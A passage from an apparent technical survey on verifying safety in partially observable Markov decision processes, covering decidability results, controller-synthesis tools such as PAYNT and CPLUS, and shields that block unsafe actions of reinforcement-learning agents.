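The hardness proof is a reduction from almost-sure safety. It starts with any POMDP, makes the bad states absorbing, and assigns a reward of 1 to safe states and 0 to bad ones. It then changes the process so that each step may also reveal the next state or visibly return the process to the start. If the agent could stay safe with probability one in the original, it still can, and its average reward is 1. Otherwise, each return to the start brings a new risk of failure, so the agent eventually fails and its average reward is 0. An algorithm that approximates the average reward with error below ½ could tell these cases apart. The safety value of the new process is also 1 or 0, so even a rough approximation of safety in revealing POMDPs takes exponential time in the worst case.

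The paper's application is a system whose sensors sometimes fail, reporting either the exact value or nothing. This fault is realistic, but many sensors instead report wrong values, and models of these are usually not revealing. Adding a small chance of revelation merely to make a model easier to analyse is also unsafe, because it can change the result. In the version of the tiger problem where listening gives no information, the agent opens the safe door with probability ½. If each attempt to listen had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing where the tiger is, the agent could keep listening until this happened and succeed with probability one.

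Belly and colleagues also study a weaker condition, under which every policy leads with probability one to infinitely many moments when the agent can work out the state. Systems that keep resetting in a way the agent can see meet this condition. The agent may have to wait exponentially long before it can work out the state. In one of their examples, which has n + 2 states, it has no chance of doing so before step 2ⁿ − 1. For this larger class, they prove that almost-sure success is decidable for some objectives and undecidable for others.

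### A hidden fact that never changes

A multiple-environment MDP consists of finitely many MDPs, called environments, that have the same states and actions but can differ in their transition probabilities. The agent sees the state but does not know which environment it is in, and the environment never changes. For instance, a doctor might see all of a patient's symptoms but not know which of three diseases is causing them. The value of a policy is its lowest probability of success in any environment, and the value of the model is the supremum of this value over all policies.

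The agent may have to randomise because the value depends on the worst case. For example, if the agent in the tiger problem had to choose a door without listening, always choosing the same door would succeed with probability 0 in one of the two environments, while tossing a coin would succeed with probability ½ in both.

*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that deciding whether the value is 1 is PSPACE-complete, and takes only polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. In a general POMDP the same question is undecidable, even for reachability. The paper also gives an algorithm that approximates the value using doubly exponential memory.

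The coin tests of the undecidability proofs cannot work in such a model, because the agent sees everything except the environment. It would see the result of every toss and could change its plan when it saw that a comparison would have no effect. Fijalkow and colleagues trace the main argument to work by Raskin and Sankur on two environments. Suppose the agent can stay forever in a set of states in both environments. If some action there has different probabilities in the two environments, the agent can repeat it until it is as confident as it likes about which environment it is in. If no action does, the agent learns nothing by staying, and an algorithm needs to consider only the ways of leaving.

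Fijalkow and colleagues generalise this argument to posterior-deterministic POMDPs. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation that follows together determine the next state. Transitions may still be random, but the observation must reveal the outcome to an agent that knew the previous state. The number of states the agent considers possible therefore never grows, and an agent that knows the state at one step also knows it at every later step.

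This class includes the original tiger problem, if the game ends when a door opens, and multiple-environment MDPs with a known probability for each environment. It excludes the hidden chain because the chain's first move leads to state 1 or state 2 with the same observation. The chain would belong to the class if it started in state 1 or state 2 with probability ½ each, because surviving a step from state 1 always means staying there. The class also excludes a robot that sometimes fails to move and cannot tell whether it has moved.

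The main theorem is that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of any posterior-deterministic POMDP to any desired precision, but it gives no bound on the running time. The algorithm explores the tree of beliefs, dropping very small probabilities, and maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value. When the agent can move forever among some supports, the algorithm handles them the way Raskin and Sankur handle their sets of states. Either the agent can learn more by staying among these supports, or only finitely many beliefs can occur.

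The counter-machine construction fails because it needs new hidden coin tosses at every letter, whereas here all the hidden randomness is in the starting state. There are only finitely many starting states, so they cannot encode the results of an unlimited number of tosses.

For safety, the main benefit of these classes is that a designer can estimate how dangerous the worst policy is, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. By making the bad states absorbing, a designer can also estimate the best probability of reaching a goal without first entering a bad state.

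All these methods approximate the value, and they may not settle a threshold exactly equal to it. An exact answer is possible if only finitely many beliefs can occur. This holds for deterministic POMDPs, where the starting state is the only source of uncertainty. Fijalkow and colleagues note that processes in which the agent observes each state after a fixed delay reduce to fully observed MDPs, so these can also be solved exactly. The agent needs to remember only the last state it saw and its actions since then. With ten states, four actions and a delay of three steps, there are at most 10 · 4³ = 640 combinations, and a linear program can decide every threshold question.

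### Searching for controllers in the general case

When a model fits none of these classes, a designer can still search for a controller and check it. The tool PAYNT tries finite-state controllers of increasing size. In principle, such a search finds a controller that beats the threshold whenever any policy does, but the number of candidates soon becomes too large. With four actions and three observations, there are 4³ = 64 deterministic controllers without memory. With five memory states, there are 15 combinations of memory state and observation, each with 4 · 5 = 20 choices of action and next memory state, which gives 20¹⁵, or about 3 · 10¹⁹, candidates.

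Chakraborty and colleagues instead use a planner to guide the search. Their program, CPLUS, combines a planner called DESPOT, the model checker Storm and a version of L*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by asking questions about its behaviour. DESPOT samples possible futures from a given history and suggests the next action. CPLUS then works as follows:

1. It asks DESPOT what to do after various sequences of observations, and records the answers in a table. Each row is a sequence of observations, and each column is a way in which the sequence might continue.
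2. It turns the table into a controller, treating sequences with identical rows as the same memory state.
3. Storm computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe. If this is above the threshold, the program returns the controller.
4. Otherwise, Storm produces a finite list of failing paths whose total probability is too high for the threshold. CPLUS looks for a point on these paths where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions, adds a column that separates the two cases, and continues from step 2. If there is no such point, it gives up.

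For the robot that must go right three times and then shuttle between two cells, the first table gives a controller with one memory state that always goes right. Storm computes that this controller leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, which exceeds the failure probability of 0.3 allowed by the safety threshold of 0.7. After CPLUS adds one column, the table gives a controller with four memory states that is safe with probability 0.729, and Storm verifies that it meets the threshold.

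Any controller that CPLUS returns is certain to meet the threshold, even if DESPOT makes mistakes, because Storm has checked it. The guarantee of finding a controller is weaker than for an exhaustive search, since CPLUS may fail when DESPOT chooses poor actions, even if a good controller exists. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS succeeds if DESPOT itself follows a finite-state policy that beats the threshold by some margin and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

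Their infinite-run safety tests use random grids in which 10% of the cells are bad. The robot starts in a random safe cell, all safe cells look alike, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it is. There were five grids of each size, and the time limit was ten minutes. The table gives the number of grids in which each program found a controller above the threshold, and the average number of beliefs that Storm explored when it was run alone.

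| Grid | CPLUS, above 0.2 | CPLUS, above 0.5 | PAYNT, above 0.2 | PAYNT, above 0.5 | Beliefs explored by Storm | Value found by Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17.8 million | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10.5 million | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 million | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 million | 0 |

Storm's value of 0 is only a lower bound, because Storm does not guarantee a safe policy from the beliefs where it stops exploring. PAYNT did best by a wide margin. It took about a hundredth of a second or less, and each of its controllers had a single memory state.

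Since all safe cells look alike, a deterministic controller with one memory state always moves the robot in the same direction. The robot can stay safe only if a wall stops it. If 10% of the cells are bad and the robot starts at random, the average probability that its path to the wall is clear is about 82% in a 5 × 5 grid, 65% in a 10 × 10 grid, 53% in a 15 × 15 grid and 44% in a 20 × 20 grid. Choosing the best of the four directions raises these probabilities. The grids are therefore easy for PAYNT, and thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 are far below what a safety-critical system would need.

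CPLUS did worse as the grids grew. One possible reason is DESPOT's default discount factor of 0.95. With this setting, a fall after 15 steps counts less than half as much as an immediate one, so distant holes have less effect on DESPOT's plans. Chakraborty and colleagues left the default unchanged but acknowledge that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to it.

Problems that require more memory gave the opposite result. In the longest hallway problem, the robot must go right 50 times and then down. In the card games, the agent draws from a deck with one card missing or duplicated, and must guess which card within a fixed number of draws. In the table, "size" is the number of memory states.

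| Problem | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm as planner | PAYNT | Value found by Storm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 50 steps | 0.99 | size 53, 139 s | size 53, 23 s | none | 1.00 |
| Missing card, 4 cards | 0.5 | size 48, 12 s | size 29, 7 s | size 2, 0.2 s | 0.91 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 0.5 | size 118, 45 s | size 47, 16 s | none | 0.85 |
| Extra card, 4 cards | 0.5 | size 356, 225 s | size 108, 184 s | none | 0.56 |
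| Extra card, 5 cards | 0.5 | none | none | none | 0.51 |

PAYNT found no controller in four of these five problems, whereas CPLUS found controllers with more than 100 memory states. But Storm by itself beat the threshold every time, and the paper's main results include no problem that only CPLUS could solve. The advantage of CPLUS over Storm here is that its controllers are often much smaller than the set of beliefs Storm explores. For the extra-card game with four cards, for example, Storm explored 2,526 beliefs, and CPLUS condensed Storm's policy into 108 memory states. CPLUS has more trouble as the number of possible observations grows, because its table needs entries for each one.

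These problems require reaching a goal within a limited number of steps, so they do not show how well CPLUS would do on infinite-run safety problems that require a lot of memory. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running CPLUS alongside other methods.

A failed search also does not show that the threshold cannot be reached. In one 20 × 20 grid, no program found a controller that is safe with probability above 0.5. Proving that none exists would require an upper bound, such as Uₙ ≤ 0.5.

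## What these results mean for shields

A shield is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Designers mostly use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program may have to take a harmful action to learn that it is harmful, and nothing guarantees that it will avoid harmful actions after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In both cases, the designer computes the shield from a model of the process and a set of bad states. The computation doesn't use the rewards, so the same shield works with any learning method.

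A shield should keep every agent safe without interfering with agents that would have been safe anyway. For safety with probability one, a single shield does both, and an algorithm can compute it. For thresholds below one, such a shield may not exist, and no algorithm can compute one in general.

### The winning region as a shield

The winning region, the set of belief supports from which some policy is safe with probability one, gives a shield directly. The shield updates the support after each observation and allows an action only if every possible next support is in the winning region. In the fog example, it blocks b in C because b leads to E, from which the agent would later have to guess.

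An agent that obeys this shield never leaves the winning region, so it never enters a bad state. The shield also blocks no action unnecessarily. If a policy is safe with probability one, it remains so after every history that can occur, so the support is always winning. This includes every support that can follow the policy's next action, so the shield allows that action.

Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that if the model includes transitions that never happen in reality, the shield becomes more cautious but never less safe. The shield can be unsafe only if the model omits a transition that can happen.

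A reach-avoid shield also blocks actions that lead to supports from which the agent can no longer reach the goal with probability one. For this shield, the model must include every transition that can occur and no others. If a jammed door occasionally opens in the model but never opens in reality, the shield may let the agent enter a room where that door is the only way to the goal. Even with a correct model, the shield does not make the agent go to the goal, although an agent that keeps trying every allowed action gets there with probability one.

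### Experiments with learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested these shields on six grid problems in which the agent sees little of its surroundings. The tasks include crossing a grid with hidden traps, managing a rover's fuel and escaping from a faster robot. They trained agents with five deep-learning methods and computed each shield in a few minutes with Junges and colleagues' SAT-based program. The table gives the number of safety violations over 5,000 episodes for one of the methods, REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. An episode lasts at most 100 steps and contains at most one violation.

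| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the safety requirement in 63% of its training episodes. In the last two rows, the agent had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. The experimenters then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero.

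The zeros follow from the theorem if the model is right, and the experiments do not test what happens when it is wrong. They show that a shield can speed up learning. In the grid with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so a learning agent came across the reward much sooner. The benefit was small in the problem with the faster robot, where the shield rarely blocked anything and random movement reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

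Carr and colleagues also tried giving the agent the belief support as an extra input instead of a shield. This helped the agent learn but did not prevent violations, because the support shows which states the agent may be in, not where its next action may lead.

The main obstacle to using these shields is the size of the support graph. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, computes a shield for each, and allows only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. For a trap grid with 401 states, computing a shield for the whole model at once had not finished after 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), while the divided computation took 27 minutes. The paper claims that its method handles models two orders of magnitude larger, but the largest full model whose size it lists has 49,235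 states, about five times as many as the largest that the undivided method could handle.

The divided shields also prevented all violations, and agents using them succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for the undivided shield and 25% without a shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents are probably not new measurements, because they match those in the earlier paper even though the new paper describes four problems instead of six.

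Dividing the model can leave the agent with no allowed action. The paper's safety theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that no allowed action leads to a bad state. Suppose we divide the fog example so that C, A1 and A2 are in one part and E, A2 and D are in another. In the first part, E is an exit where nothing further happens, so the shield for that part allows b in C. Once the agent is in E, the second shield has no safe action to allow. A shield for the undivided model would have blocked b in C.

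### Shields that accept some risk

In the tiger problem, a support-based shield never lets the agent open a door, because both positions of the tiger stay in the support however many sounds the agent hears. A useful shield for this problem has to allow some risk, so it needs probabilities as well as supports.

Let the value of an action after a history be the highest probability of staying safe forever that any policy achieves if it takes that action next. The action's risk is one minus its value. An exact probabilistic shield allows an action if and only if its value meets a threshold. The threshold can take several forms:

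- The absolute form allows an action if its value is at least λ.
- The relative form allows an action if its value is at least δ times the value of the best action.
- The risk-relative form allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk of any action.

*TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) uses the first two forms in a program that builds shields. The third form comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020). Both papers assume the shield sees the full state, and their experiments count only failures within a fixed number of steps.

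The relative and risk-relative forms can differ sharply. Suppose one action is certain to be safe, another is safe with probability 0.99, and δ = 0.95. The relative form allows both. The risk-relative form blocks the second action, and would do so for every δ above zero, because the lowest risk is zero. In the tiger problem, listening forever carries no risk, so the risk-relative shield never lets the agent open a door either. It allows a risky action only when every action is risky. If the lowest risk is 10% and δ = 0.5, it allows actions with a risk of up to 20%.

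In the absolute form, the shield may block every action. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the agent must open a door after three sounds. At the start, the value of listening is 0.939, so the shield allows it. If the first two sounds disagree, which happens about a quarter of the time, every action has a value of at most 0.85, so the shield blocks them all. The designer then needs a fallback, such as taking the safest action available. The relative forms always allow the best action, so they don't have this problem.

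### Why no algorithm can build exact probabilistic shields

No algorithm can take any POMDP and threshold λ and return an exact probabilistic shield, which is a program that correctly decides, after every history, which actions to allow. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether the safety value of any POMDP is at least λ, which is undecidable for every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

For the absolute form, take any POMDP P and add a new start state with two actions. "Enter" starts P, and "decline" leads to an absorbing safe state. The value of "enter" is the safety value v of P, so the shield allows "enter" exactly when v is at least λ. Building the shield and checking whether it allows "enter" would therefore decide the threshold problem.

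For the relative form, choose a λ no greater than δ and replace "decline" with a gamble that is safe with probability λ/δ. With probability λ/δ it leads to an absorbing safe state, and otherwise to a bad one. There are two cases:

- If v is at most λ/δ, the gamble is the best action, so the shield allows "enter" exactly when v is at least δ · λ/δ = λ.
- If v is greater than λ/δ, then "enter" is the best action and the shield allows it. Here v is also greater than λ, because λ/δ is at least λ.

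In both cases, the shield allows entering P exactly when v is at least λ. For example, if δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.45, the gamble is safe with probability ½.

For the risk-relative form, the gamble must have a risk of δ(1 − λ). If the gamble has the lowest risk, the shield allows "enter" when δ(1 − v) is at most δ(1 − λ), which again means v is at least λ. If "enter" has a lower risk than the gamble, the shield allows "enter", and v is greater than λ. This construction works for every positive δ and every λ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9 and λ = ½, the gamble has a risk of 0.45.

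Setting δ = 1 does not help, because the shield then allows only the safest actions and has to recognise when two actions are equally safe. Such ties are common in symmetrical problems. In the tiger problem, before the agent has heard anything, opening either door has a value of exactly ½. We can see this from the symmetry of the two doors, but no algorithm can recognise every tie.

Exact shields can still be computed for some models, although the proofs rule out a general method. If only finitely many beliefs can occur, a linear program gives the value of every action. If the current support is winning, the risk-relative shield allows only actions with zero risk, so it is the same as the support-based shield.

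### A shield with a small tolerance

An algorithm can build a shield that allows every action with value at least λ and blocks every action with value less than λ − ε, where ε is a tolerance as small as the designer likes. The shield may either allow or block actions with values in between.

After each history, the shield computes the belief. For each action, it then runs the approximation algorithm until the two bounds on the value are within ε of each other, and allows the action if the lower bound is at least λ − ε. The lower bound is then at most ε below the value and never above it, so the shield allows every action whose value is at least λ and no action whose value is below λ − ε.

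The lower bound comes with a finite-state controller that achieves it. So whenever the shield allows an action, it has a backup policy that takes this action and then stays safe with probability at least λ − ε. The shield can hand control to this policy at any time.

The same method works for the relative form. If the shield computes each value with an error of at most ε/2, it can allow every action whose value is at least δ times the best value and block every action with a value more than ε below that threshold.

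A designer can compute these values in advance for a finite grid of beliefs, and the shield can then look up the grid point closest to the current belief. The error from rounding is limited because, for any fixed policy, moving some probability from one state to another changes the probability of staying safe by at most the amount moved, so the value of an action changes by no more than that either. With four possible states, rounding every probability to a whole percentage gives a grid of 176,851 beliefs and changes the value by at most 0.01. The shield should still track the exact belief and round it only for the lookup, since otherwise the rounding errors could build up.

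The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of states, and the horizon needed for each value can be enormous. Unlike the support-based shield, a tolerant shield also needs accurate transition probabilities.

### Why the tolerance doesn't help with goals

A threshold shield for a reach-avoid objective would compare λ with the highest probability of reaching the goal without first entering a bad state. No algorithm can build such a shield, even with a tolerance, because no algorithm can approximate this probability.

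Suppose λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.8, so that the shield must allow actions with value at least 0.9, must block actions with value below 0.1, and may allow or block the rest. Let the agent's first choice be whether to enter a POMDP built from a two-counter machine by Condon and Lipton's construction. The value of entering is above 0.99 if the machine halts and below 0.01 if it doesn't, so we can determine whether the machine halts from the shield's decision. The same argument works for any λ below 1 and any ε below λ, because the construction can make the two values as close to 1 and 0 as we like.

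A one-sided shield is still possible. It searches for a controller that takes the proposed action and then reaches the goal with probability above λ, and it allows the action only if it finds one in time. Every action it allows meets this threshold, but it may block others that do too. A two-sided tolerant shield is possible if the task has a time limit, or if the model belongs to a class whose reachability values can be approximated, such as revealing POMDPs.

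### Shields that look only a few steps ahead

Most probabilistic shields count only failures within the next h steps. When h is fixed, an algorithm can compute the values exactly even under partial observation, so exact shields are computable in all three forms. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a method that learns a most-permissive policy for reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps, but it increases the number of actions exponentially.

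A short horizon is often the only sensible choice. If every step carries a risk of at least 0.1% whatever the agent does, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The absolute form would block every action, and the relative forms would allow every action, because all actions are equally bad. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the probability of staying safe for 14 steps is about 98.6%, and the shield can distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. Könighofer and colleagues suggest matching the horizon to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

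In one simulation, a drone delivered packages between buildings while the wind sometimes pushed it off course. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and limited the risk of a crash to 0%, 3% or 5%. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with a limit of 3% or 5% than with no shield or a limit of 0%. The 0% limit forced it to take a long detour around the buildings.

A shield that checks only a fixed number of steps ahead may let the agent into situations where it is bound to fail later. Suppose a one-way corridor ends in a pit after 20 steps. A shield that checks ten steps ahead lets the agent enter and detects the pit only when the agent can no longer turn back.

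Jansen and colleagues ran into this problem in the game Pac-Man, where their shield looked ten steps ahead. With one ghost in a small maze, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. They explain that a ten-step shield could not keep the agent from being surrounded before it finished the game.

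Another shortcut is to start with a shield for an agent that sees the state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) takes this approach for models whose probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. Its shield allows an action if, under every belief consistent with the history, the state-based shield would allow it with probability at least β.

Like the state-based filters in the fog example, the new shield lets the agent go from C through E to a point where it has to guess between A2 and D. There, the shield blocks both actions if β is above ½. Otherwise it allows both, and each is fatal with probability ½. The check comes too late because it assumes that the agent will see the state from the next step on.

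### Small risks that add up

Even an exact probabilistic shield does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent can either rest, which is always safe, or take a shortcut, which brings it back to the same state with probability 0.9 and is fatal otherwise. Since the agent could rest forever after surviving the shortcut, the value of the shortcut is 0.9. A shield with λ = 0.9 therefore allows it every time, but an agent that takes it ten times survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

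This problem also arises under full observation. The value of an action is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not enforce this. With λ = 1 the problem disappears, because the product of any number of ones is one. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a similar example and accept the consequence, because counting risks that the agent has already survived would make the shield conservative and hard to compute.

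Jansen and colleagues consider a shield that assumes the worst about the agent's later choices, but warn that it may leave the agent with no allowed action. In the shortcut example, this shield would block even resting, since the agent might rest now and take the shortcut repeatedly later.

The exact absolute shield does limit the total risk for a blind agent, which cannot observe whether it survived the shortcut. After the first use, the agent's belief gives probability 0.1 to the bad state. A second use would lower the probability of being safe to 0.81, so the shield blocks it. The shield does not limit the total risk when the agent sees that it has survived, because it is then certain that it is safe and the earlier risk no longer counts.

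A shield that limits the total risk must therefore remember the risks the agent has taken, but memory is not always enough. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a fully observed process with five states in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agent that already respects it.

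For a risk limit of ½, the process begins with a fair coin toss that sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has one safe action and one fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room has a total risk of ½, which is within the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never blocks either policy must allow the fatal action in both rooms, because its decision can depend only on the room the agent is in and not on what the agent would have done in the other one. It therefore also allows a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms and is certain to fail.

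Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that achieve one of the two aims fully and the other partly. Their optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It adds up the extra risk along the current run and blocks any action that would push the sum over the limit. In the shortcut example with a limit of 0.1, it allows the shortcut once but blocks a second use, which would bring the sum to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. In the example with two rooms, however, it allows the fatal action in either room, because each adds only ½ to the sum.

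Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the situations that did not arise. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that allows no risk at all. Their saturated shields fall between the two. A saturated shield always respects the limit, but could break it if it allowed anything more. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room.

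Heck and colleagues also build such shields gradually from records of what the agent has tried to do. The shield blocks a new risky action in the current episode, checks whether allowing it would keep the total risk within the limit, and if so allows it from the next episode on. The delay is necessary because a shield that could add permissions in the middle of an episode would approve the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 1.

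Their shields are for fully observed processes, but an algorithm can also limit the total risk in a POMDP. The shield keeps a required safety probability r, which starts at λ, and a finite-state controller that achieves at least r from the current belief. When the agent proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. For each observation that may follow, it finds a controller and computes its probability of staying safe from the new belief.
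2. It averages these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of the observation. If the average is below r, it blocks the action.
3. Otherwise it allows the action. After the actual observation, the new requirement is the probability from step 1 for that observation, multiplied by r and divided by the average.

The requirement can rise or fall with each observation, but its average over all possible observations is r. Its average over all possible histories therefore remains λ after any number of steps. The probability that the agent is still safe is never below the requirement, so the agent stays safe with probability at least λ, whatever it tries to do. If the shield considers the old controller's continuation in step 1, it never blocks every action, because the controller's next action passes the test. The shield needs an initial controller that achieves λ, and a search will find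 one whenever the safety value is above λ.

In the shortcut example with λ = 0.9, the shield allows the shortcut at first. If the agent takes it and survives, the requirement rises to 1 · 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the shield blocks the shortcut from then on. If the agent rests first, the requirement remains 0.9 and the agent can still take the shortcut later.

In the two-room example with λ = ½, the requirement is ½ in both rooms, so the shield blocks the fatal action in both. It could instead set the requirement to 0 in the left room and 1 in the right room, which also averages ½ and would allow the fatal action on the left. By the theorem of Heck and colleagues, no rule for dividing the requirement can accommodate every agent that respects the limit, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.
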